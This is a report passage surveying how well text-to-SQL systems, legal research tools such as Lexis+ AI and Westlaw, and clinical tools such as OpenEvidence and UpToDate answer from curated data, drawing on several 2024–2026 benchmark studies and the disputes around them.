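StatGPT's method is closely related to text-to-SQL. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026), published by Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, gives a detailed example in which someone asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004.

The program first has to find the right table among more than a thousand. It searches their titles and descriptions, much as a RAG system searches passages. It then gives the language model a description of the best candidates, including their columns and the codes used in them. This step matters because the table itself contains almost no words. The model next has to match each part of the question to a column and a code:

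| Words in the question | Column | Code |
|---|---|---|
| students | `EnrolledPupilsStudents_2` | the figure to fetch |
| primary schools | `EducationType` | `A025280` |
| Roman Catholic | `IdeologicalBasis` | `A041917` |
| small | `Schoolsize` | `A041906`, fewer than 101 pupils |
| 2003 and 2004 | `Periods` | `2003SJ00` and `2004SJ00` |

Finally, the model writes a query that selects the rows with these codes and averages the enrolment figures. The database runs it and returns 13,755.

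The figure of 13,755 is the total number of children in all schools with fewer than 101 pupils, averaged over the two years. It is the reference answer and reflects a reasonable reading of the question, but it would be useless to somebody who wanted the average size of a school, even though the query was correct.

Matching words to values can also fail in a simpler way. In the Stanford lecture *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Structured Data on Small Domains*, Lam and Liu describe a restaurant assistant that searched for "coffee" when a user asked for a café. The database had no such category, so the search returned nothing. Their remedy is a step that replaces the model's word with the closest existing categories, in this case "coffee & tea" and "cafe".

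### A query that runs and returns the wrong series

An empty result at least warns the user that something went wrong. Consider a question about Germany's unemployment rate in 2019, put to a simplified table with rounded figures:

| Country | Year | Measure | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 2019 | `UR` | Unemployment rate | 5 |
| DE | 2019 | `UR_ILO` | Unemployment rate, ILO concept | 3 |

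The label of `UR` matches the user's words exactly, so the model writes:

```
SELECT value FROM labour_market
WHERE country = 'DE' AND year = 2019 AND measure = 'UR';
```

The query returns 5%, an official figure that counts people registered with the employment office, including some who have a part-time job of a few hours a week. The other rate follows the definition of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It comes from a survey and counts only people who have no work, are looking for it and could start soon. If the user compares the 5% with Spain's ILO rate of about 14%, Spanish unemployment looks less than three times as high as German unemployment. Under the ILO definition, it was nearly five times as high. A citation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the source is real and does contain the number.

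A definitions layer makes this error less likely. It is a file that lists what each code counts, its unit, and when to use it, and the people who know the data maintain it. The entry for `UR` might read "national definition; do not use to compare countries". If the user has mentioned Spain, this note makes the model more likely to choose `UR_ILO`.

Even a perfect definitions layer can't determine which rate a user means by "What was unemployment in Germany in 2019?" The system can ask whether they want the rate based on registrations or the one that is comparable between countries. PRECISE gave its users this kind of choice. But official tables also distinguish age groups, regions and seasonal adjustment, and few people will answer five questions to get one number. A system could run the query for each reading and ask only when the results differ noticeably. Otherwise it can choose a default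 and state it in the answer, for example "5%, counting people registered as unemployed". Lam and Liu similarly suggest translating the query back into English for the user to read.

### Statistics Netherlands tests the models

Lageweg and colleagues built their school example into LOCuST, a benchmark with 2,241 of the office's tables and 2,559 questions in English and Dutch. It includes a large set of labels, units and definitions for the codes. These definitions matter because "green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another, municipalities merge from one year to the next, and in 2023 the office changed how it calculates electricity prices for its consumer price index. The test software also rejects some meaningless arithmetic, such as adding two percentages that measure different things.

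The researchers tested four models on about 300 questions in each language. The English scores below run from 0 to 1, and both missing and extra items lower them. "Right data" measures how closely the columns and codes in the model's query match those in the reference query, and "right numbers" does the same for the figures returned.

| Model | Right data, tables supplied | Right numbers, tables supplied | Right data, model's program finds tables | Right numbers, model's program finds tables |
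|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Much of the loss between the left and right halves of the table comes from the search. For 35% of the English questions and 44% of the Dutch ones, the best search program did not have all the necessary tables among its first five results.

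The paper's harshest result, that no model got more than 12% right, somewhat understates the models' accuracy. It uses the usual strict measure, which requires the output to match the reference exactly and so also fails correct answers in the wrong layout. For example, when asked how much electricity went to the culture, sports and recreation sector in the town of Amstelveen in 2010, GPT 6 returned the right number but scored zero because the reference also listed the region, year and sector. Even under a more lenient version of the measure, models gave correct answers that failed in this way on 17% to 53% of all questions, depending on the model and language.

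Most of the remaining errors came from queries that ran but were wrong. Only 6.5% of the queries written from supplied tables failed to run. Far more often, a query left out a necessary filter, in 18% to 23% of the English cases and 27% to 35% of the Dutch ones, usually because the model had chosen a wrong code instead. All four models chose wrong codes on the same 45 English and 79 Dutch questions, so the difficulty seems to lie in the questions and tables themselves, and a better model might not have avoided these errors.

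Real users may get less accurate answers than these scores suggest. A program generated the queries, GPT-4.1 drafted a question for each, and four of the office's experts corrected the drafts, so many questions spell out details that a member of the public would omit. The test also has no unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether a model would respond that the office doesn't publish a figure. Lageweg and colleagues leave this for future work.

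Other statistical bodies are at earlier stages. *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB data portal* (Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) applies RAG to the European Central Bank's statistics. A Eurostat talk, *Generative AI for Dissemination* (2026), stresses the role of metadata, the descriptions that make up a definitions layer. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* programme likewise aims to structure and document its data so that AI systems can use it reliably. Statistics Netherlands found this part of the problem hardest.

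### BIRD, Spider 2.0 and their answer keys

Most research on text-to-SQL uses two other benchmarks. BIRD has nearly 11,000 public questions about databases on subjects such as schools and motor racing, and Spider 2.0 imitates the large, messy databases of companies. When Lam and Liu gave their lecture, the best system scored 40% on BIRD. Scores have risen a great deal since, but the answer keys contain so many errors that the scores are hard to interpret.

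Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent check each reference query against its database and people review every problem it reported. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 questions (62.8%) from the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake database platform. These totals include questions that were merely ambiguous. Spider's developers updated the answer key in October 2025, after the audit, so the second figure may be out of date.

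Many of the errors resemble the German unemployment example. One BIRD question asks for the school with the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. Other reference queries calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives a figure one year too high for anyone whose birthday hasn't come yet that year. In Spider 2.0, a query about the weather at a point in the Persian Gulf swaps latitude and longitude, so it searches northern Ukraine instead. The experts who wrote these queries made these silent errors even though they had time to study the databases.

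To find out how much this matters, Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and reran 16 open-source systems from the August 2025 leaderboard. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while another system fell from fourth to thirteenth. The corrected ranking correlated only weakly with the original (0.32), so an organisation that chose a product by its leaderboard rank could easily have picked the wrong one. It would learn more by testing products on a hundred of its own staff's questions, with answers its experts have checked.

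Real databases are also harder than the ones in most benchmarks. Half of BIRD's tables have five columns or fewer, while some of the Dutch tables have more than 1,200. Lageweg and colleagues cite research showing that abbreviated column names and in-house jargon make company databases hard to interpret without added descriptions.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three real databases of hospital records, wearable sensor data, and US companies' financial filings. The models received no question and had to explore the data and report what they found. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, uncovered 47.7% of the facts on the researchers' checklists. It did much better on company filings (61% to 78%) than on hospital records (33% to 36%). Because the test gave 2025 models a harder task than answering a question, the results are weak evidence about tools that only look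 up figures. They are more relevant to a hospital that wants an agent to explore patient records on its own.

### Small models that write SQL

There is little direct evidence on small models trained for SQL. The 16 systems Jin and Zhu evaluated included CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model with 15 billion parameters, somewhat above the usual limit for "small". Its score fell from 56% to 52% when they corrected the answer key, the largest drop among the 16. In two cases it lost the point because it had counted duplicates, the same mistake the people who wrote the key had made. Training on examples from a flawed benchmark may have taught it to repeat such mistakes.

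General models of moderate size had mixed results. On the Dutch statistics, Qwen 3.8 did clearly worse than GPT 6 and Claude 5, neither of which is its maker's strongest model. *ClaimDB* (2026) asked 30 models to check claims against large databases and say whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient to judge it. GPT-5 mini came first, and more than half of the models scored below 55%. Most open models did badly, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, matched the best commercial ones. As with faithfulness to documents, the choice of model matters at least as much as its size.

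None of these tests compares a model under 10 billion parameters, trained for one organisation's database and supplied with its definitions, with a frontier model given the same definitions. A small SQL model is most plausible when it serves a single database, since it would have only one set of codes to learn. It is encouraging that DataGemma's 7-billion-parameter model wrote requests for figures as accurately as a model four times its size, but those requests were in plain English and another program handled the codes.

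### SUQL: tables and free text in one query

Some questions need both a table and a document. Lam and Liu's restaurant database has columns for location, cuisine and rating, but also free-text customer reviews. If someone wants a quiet Italian restaurant in Palo Alto with at least four stars, ordinary SQL can handle everything except "quiet", which appears only in the reviews.

Their group at Stanford developed SUQL, short for Structured and Unstructured Query Language, for such cases. It keeps SQL and adds functions that pass a piece of text to a language model. One of them answers a question about the text, so the query can contain a condition like this:

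```
WHERE location = 'Palo Alto'
AND 'italian' = ANY(cuisines)
AND rating >= 4
AND answer(reviews, 'Is this restaurant quiet?') = 'Yes'
```

The database applies the exact conditions first, and the model reads reviews only for the restaurants that remain. This saves a lot of computing and removes the need to fit every review into the model's input.

Official statistics also mix tables with text, because warnings about a series often appear in footnotes. A query that uses both could fetch unemployment rates for ten countries and leave out any whose notes mention a change of definition. Similarly, a hospital could look for patients over 65 on a certain drug whose discharge letters mention dizziness. The age and prescription would come straight from the table, but a language model would have to find the mentions of dizziness in the letters and could misread them. The hospital would therefore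 want to see which results depend on the model's reading, and the sentence behind each one.

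## Legal research tools

Judgments and statutes are free text, but legal publishers have spent decades adding structure to them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the business in the United States. Their editors summarise each case's points of law, sort cases by subject and flag those that later courts have overruled. Thomson Reuters sued a start-up, Ross Intelligence, for copying its editors' work. It also owns Practical Law, a library of more than 90,000 guides, templates and checklists that over 650 lawyers write and maintain. Few fields have anything closer to the curated database that advocates of narrow systems want.

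In 2023 a judge sanctioned a New York lawyer who had cited cases that ChatGPT invented, which gave lawyers a pressing reason to want tools tied to vetted databases. Over the following months LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters connected language models to their databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced fabrication "to nearly zero".

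These legal research products are specialized, but they don't use small models. Westlaw's appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4, so tests of it show what curated sources add to a large model, not whether a small model could do the same job.

### The Stanford test

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, reports the first systematic test of these products. The team, mostly at Stanford, put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the Practical Law library. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

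For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4 without a database. They told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess more often.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted even a true answer as a fabrication if the source it cited did not support it. Their own example is the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?":

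| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Fabricated |
| No | Fabricated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal | Incomplete |

LexisNexis's promise meant only that each linked case exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would keep that promise.

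The first three columns below show each tool's results in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, shows fabrications as a share of the answers that were either accurate or fabricated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Fabricated | Fabricated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 63 | 17 | 46 |
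| GPT-4 without a database | 49 | 8 | 43 | 47 |

All three legal tools fabricated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable when it answered. The two Thomson Reuters tools fabricated less mostly because they answered fewer questions. Under the 3-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for errors, Lexis+ AI would score 14 per 100 questions, Ask Practical Law AI −31, Westlaw −57 and GPT-4 −80, while a tool that declined every question would score 0.

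Part of Westlaw's high rate may come from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. A lawyer would also need more time to check it.

### Why legal searches go wrong

A legal research tool must find passages that have authority as well as resemble the question. A passage's authority depends on which court wrote it, when, and whether a later court or legislature has changed the rule. For example, a Texas judgment may match a Californian's question word for word but not be binding in California.

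Legal research tools can miss the right passage when it shares few words with the question. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. It seems to have searched for the question's own words instead of first working out the legal issue, as a lawyer would. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

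Users also ask questions based on false assumptions. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell*, but when asked why she dissented, Ask Practical Law AI gave her views on imported copyrighted works. In the main test, however, the tools did better on questions with false assumptions than on any other type. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer.

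### A wrong answer with a valid citation

One of the study's examples shows how a search can go wrong without any obvious malfunction. The researchers tried this example before registering their questions, so the results above do not include it.

1. They asked Lexis+ AI what standard of review applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. The correct answer is "rational basis", a lenient test that the Supreme Court adopted in *Dobbs* in 2022. *Dobbs* overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which had prohibited any "undue burden" on abortion before the fetus is viable.
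2. The tool found *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that describes the *Casey* test and so closely matches the question.
3. The model wrote that the undue burden test is "currently" the governing standard, and cited *Reynolds*.
4. LexisNexis's citation checker put a positive symbol beside *Reynolds*, because no court has overturned that case.

The link worked, the symbol was correct and the model probably repeated what the passage said, but the answer was wrong. Most American lawyers know about *Dobbs* and would notice the error. They would be less likely to catch another Lexis+ AI error, about whether police may search a car without a warrant when the driver has no identification. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it.

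### Misattributed citations

A misattributed citation points to a real source for something that the source does not say or no longer supports. The study contains many kinds:

- Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided.
- It reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they created in the game Second Life. The passage actually described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.
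- It attributed to a full appeals court the ruling of a smaller panel that the full court had overruled.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law, citing the judgment that struck it down.

A lawyer can easily expose an invented case by searching for its name, but catching a misattributed citation means reading the case and comparing it with the answer. This weakens the claim that citations let users catch the remaining errors. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard measures of its benefit, because checking the output took so much effort.

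A safeguard in Westlaw's tool may have made some errors harder to find. The tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it writes the answer first and then adds citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the false rule stays in the answer without the link that would have shown the user it was wrong.

The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to identify likely causes, which often overlapped. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's fabrications and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant case, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Westlaw needed a model that makes fewer such errors, so it is a poor candidate for switching to a smaller one.

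*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper, argues that graders should check both that a citation exists and that the source supports the statement for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. An editor's red flag on a whole case only partly shows whether it still supports a statement, because courts often overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact.

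### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. It left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" claim was about the Westlaw tool. LexisNexis used the results to advertise that its tool gave accurate answers more than three times as often as its rival's.

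The objection explains why Ask Practical Law AI left so many questions unanswered, but it does not excuse the 17% of answers it fabricated, because a tool should decline questions its collection does not cover. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, which they added to the study within weeks. It fabricated answers about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions were deliberately hard, with many on recent changes in the law and disagreements between courts. Magesh and colleagues say that their results do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. However, outsiders cannot check the 90% figure, and lawyers most need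 research help with hard questions.

LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower fabrication rate and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after the test. Greg Lambert, a law firm's knowledge officer who had criticised the first version of the study, still concluded that both vendors had promised too much.

Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters wrote in *AI on Trial*, a reply on the company's blog, that the tools should "never be used as a replacement for a thorough research process". Some lawyers use them that way anyway. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. *Commit or Abstain?*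 (2026) describes that case and cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most reported cases have involved general chatbots, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), but case counts are a poor guide to how often either kind of tool fails, because nobody counts the filings without errors.

### Legal products against ChatGPT and lawyers

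GPT-4 had no access to sources in the Stanford test, but lawyers can now use general chatbots that search the web. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared one such chatbot, ChatGPT, with three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Contributors including several large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and Vals later dropped one question. Vals put the questions to all four products in July 2025, and lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

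Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, "authoritativeness" (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

| | Legal products | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% on average (78–81%) | 80% |
| Quality of sources | 6 points higher on average | |
| Types of question on which it was more accurate | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

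The specialised products scored higher than ChatGPT on sources and the same on accuracy. Their six-point lead on sources adds about 2.4 points to the overall score. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web, while the legal products often searched only their own databases.

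These percentages are average marks, so they can't be compared with Stanford's shares of accurate answers. The scoring also did not reward caution, since wrong answers and failures to answer both earned zero for accuracy. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment, it sometimes said so and then answered from its own knowledge, which earned it partial marks. The report gives no separate fabrication rate, so it doesn't show whether the legal products were safer.

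The lawyers did better than the overall scores suggest on questions that required context. One question was whether California law lets investors cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question. On other questions, the lawyers lost marks because their answers were shorter than the reference answers.

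Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent from the benchmark. Vals let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Such withdrawals probably make the published group look better than the market as a whole. At least one participant is also a Vals customer.

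### Fifty-state surveys

Lawyers often need to know which of the 50 states have a certain rule. Vals included only one such question, and every participant struggled with it. Afane and colleagues tested the task on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Their answer key came from a report that federal lawyers spend more than six months compiling each year.

Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% of questions correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%. An ordinary RAG system had scored about two thirds in an earlier study, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key but also reported 596 that were not in it, while Lexis+ AI found only 29%. Westlaw accepted questions of at most 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the explanation they gave the other tools.

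The research tool STARA scored 83%. It first supplements each section of a state's laws with the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. It then filters the sections by keyword and has a language model check every remaining section, not just the few closest matches. This is slower and more expensive, but a survey of state laws is of little use if it omits states without warning.

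STARA's errors also exposed gaps in the federal report, whose lawyers had missed five states with programmes or laws to help unemployed people start businesses. After the researchers corrected such omissions, STARA's score rose to 92%. They made these corrections mainly for STARA, which some of them had helped to build, so the 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores. The omissions matter for narrow systems in general, because even a team of experts with months to work on one subject left gaps that a tool answering only from their report would have repeated.

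### The same legal sources with a small model

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) varied model size by comparing four models on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code in French. It tested each model with keyword search and with embedding search. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

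| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, embedding | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral (about 47 billion) | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

The small model did worst in three of the four columns. The gap is larger than it appears from the GDPR figures, because GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, compared with 11 for Llama, so it had more chances to fail. 1.5% of GPT-5's claims lacked support, compared with 4.6% of Llama's.

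The choice of search program also mattered. GPT-5 did much worse with the embedding search, where Mixtral matched or beat it on both collections. The civil code figures need some caution. The paper separately reports how many answers contradicted the evidence outright, which should be a subset of the answers in the table, but for half of the systems that number is higher than the number in the table.

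Das and colleagues also tried 142 new questions written by legal experts, and the systems did badly on those with false assumptions. The Stanford team had found that commercial tools did best on such questions, so a home-made system may lack safeguards that the vendors have added. Llama 3.1 is also a general model from 2024 with no training specifically for answering from sources. None of these studies tested a small model trained for that task and connected to Westlaw's or LexisNexis's collection.

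## Clinical reference tools: OpenEvidence and UpToDate against general models

Hospitals have long paid for reference works that experts keep current, and two widely used products now combine such material with a language model. OpenEvidence is free to verified American clinicians and carries advertising. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). UpToDate Expert AI adds a language model to UpToDate, a reference work that doctors have consulted for decades. In June 2026, one research team reported that general chatbots gave better answers than both products, while another reported that OpenEvidence gave better answers than general chatbots.

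Both teams let the general models search the web. The Stanford researchers who tested legal tools gave GPT-4 no sources, so the medical studies are closer to a hospital's choice between a specialised product and a frontier model that can look things up.

### How the products work

Both products rely on retrieval, like Ren's assistant for midwives, but they search much larger collections. In one lightly reworded example, a doctor asked OpenEvidence how soon after delivery to recheck HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, in a patient with prediabetes. OpenEvidence answers such questions with a short text and references.

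According to Vera Health, a competitor, OpenEvidence has content agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, while UpToDate Expert AI answers from UpToDate's own text. Physicians write UpToDate's articles and revise them as the evidence changes, so UpToDate is closer to the curated database that advocates want. Journal articles are peer-reviewed but are not rewritten when later trials contradict them, so OpenEvidence's search program and model have to sort newer findings from older ones.

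Outsiders don't know which language models OpenEvidence and UpToDate run on, or how many parameters those models have. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as trained on medical literature, which would make it a medically trained model like Meditron as well as a search tool, but no test so far has separated the effect of the training from the effect of the search.

The German site heise nevertheless headlined its report on the first June study, Dennstädt's *Medicine*, with the claim that leading models outperform "specialized small language models". The researchers had not measured model size. In the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature Medicine* published with the study, one reviewer asked for a clearer title because both products are large language models at their core.

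### General models ahead

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison used 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote marking checklists. The general models scored higher on both, though Claude's lead on MedQA was not statistically significant. OpenEvidence answered 89.6% of the exam questions correctly, and its maker had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

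For the version that *Nature Medicine* published on 12 June 2026, the team switched to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and added a third test of 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its private GPT chatbot during routine care. They also added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Twelve US physicians scored the answers, three to each, from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

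Gemini scored highest on MedQA, at 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The table shows the results of the other two tests.

| System | HealthBench | Physicians' average score on real queries | Queries declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% |
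| Google AI Overview | not tested | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical products, which did no better than a search engine's free summary. But the gap was modest, and every system's average was acceptable by the team's standard, a score of 3 or 4. The physicians agreed only weakly about individual answers, although 89% to 95% of their scores were within a point of each other.

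OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity. The team later sorted 101 physicians' comments on low-scoring answers, and OpenEvidence had the most problems of any system. Physicians called its answers incomplete in 15 comments, disorganised in 13 and missing safety-critical information in 12, but reported a factual error in only four. Comments were optional, so these counts are a rough guide.

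UpToDate Expert AI declined almost a fifth of the queries, which is the kind of caution that advocates of narrow systems want. These refusals brought no measurable gain in safety, since the six systems didn't differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful or fabricated content, though a sample of 100 queries could easily have been too small to detect a real gain.

### Objections to the study

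MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general models may have been trained on their questions and answers. A reviewer also pointed out that OpenAI created HealthBench, that its GPT-4.1 graded the answers in the study's first version, and that its GPT-5 ranked first. Vishwanath and his co-authors then replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three judges, the same three general models they were testing. The reviewer still considered the study circular and wrote that "we are being played by the tech companies."

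Replacing GPT-4.1 with the panel as judge lowered OpenEvidence's HealthBench score from 74.3% to 62.6% and UpToDate's from 75.2% to 61.3%. The panel seems to have marked answers collected in autumn 2025, since the team reports going back to the two products only for the hospital queries. The published comparison therefore compares the clinical tools of autumn 2025 with general models from February 2026. The clinical tools' MedQA scores are also the same in both versions.

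The hospital queries had never been published, so the charge of contamination doesn't apply to them. At the reviewer's urging, the team now calls the physicians' scores its primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary. However, the team has released only some examples of these queries. UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible", according to Spichak.

The reviewer also objected that the team had typed questions into the clinical products in a browser but queried the general models through an API, an interface for automated requests. The researchers answered that the clinical products had no public API. They declined to match the length or format of the answers because doctors also have to deal with a product's verbosity in real use.

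OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged on X that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, that it had refused, and that the paper had then "coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, who co-supervised the study, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and institution required. He declined to comment further, leaving it unclear whether the researchers had made the request. The preprint disclosed that Oermann consults for Google, which makes Gemini.

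A rejected request would be a reason to distrust the team's choices, such as which questions to sample and products to test, but it would not explain the scores of 12 physicians who didn't know which system they were judging. Outsiders could check the sampling if the team released the 100 queries.

### OpenEvidence ahead

OpenEvidence started emailing physicians for the second study on 16 June, four days after the first one appeared. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used questions that American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June and that Claude Opus 4.6 had then reworded slightly. Many were short look-ups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass.

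The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician received questions from their own specialty. For every question, software picked two of the four systems at random and showed their answers side by side, in the same format and without names. The physician judged which answer was better, or whether they were about equal, on five measures. About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the others also saw the citations. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions.

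Feng and colleagues summarised the results as a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ all comparisons, including ties

On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the other 40.3%. The win difference is 45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 points. A system's overall figure is the average of its win differences against the other three systems, so it can run from −100 (it always loses) to 100 (it always wins). The main analysis, in the first four columns of figures below, used only the physicians who saw no citations.

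| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | OpenEvidence, citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 | 35.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 | 46.2 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 | 59.3 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 | 59.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 | 51.6 |

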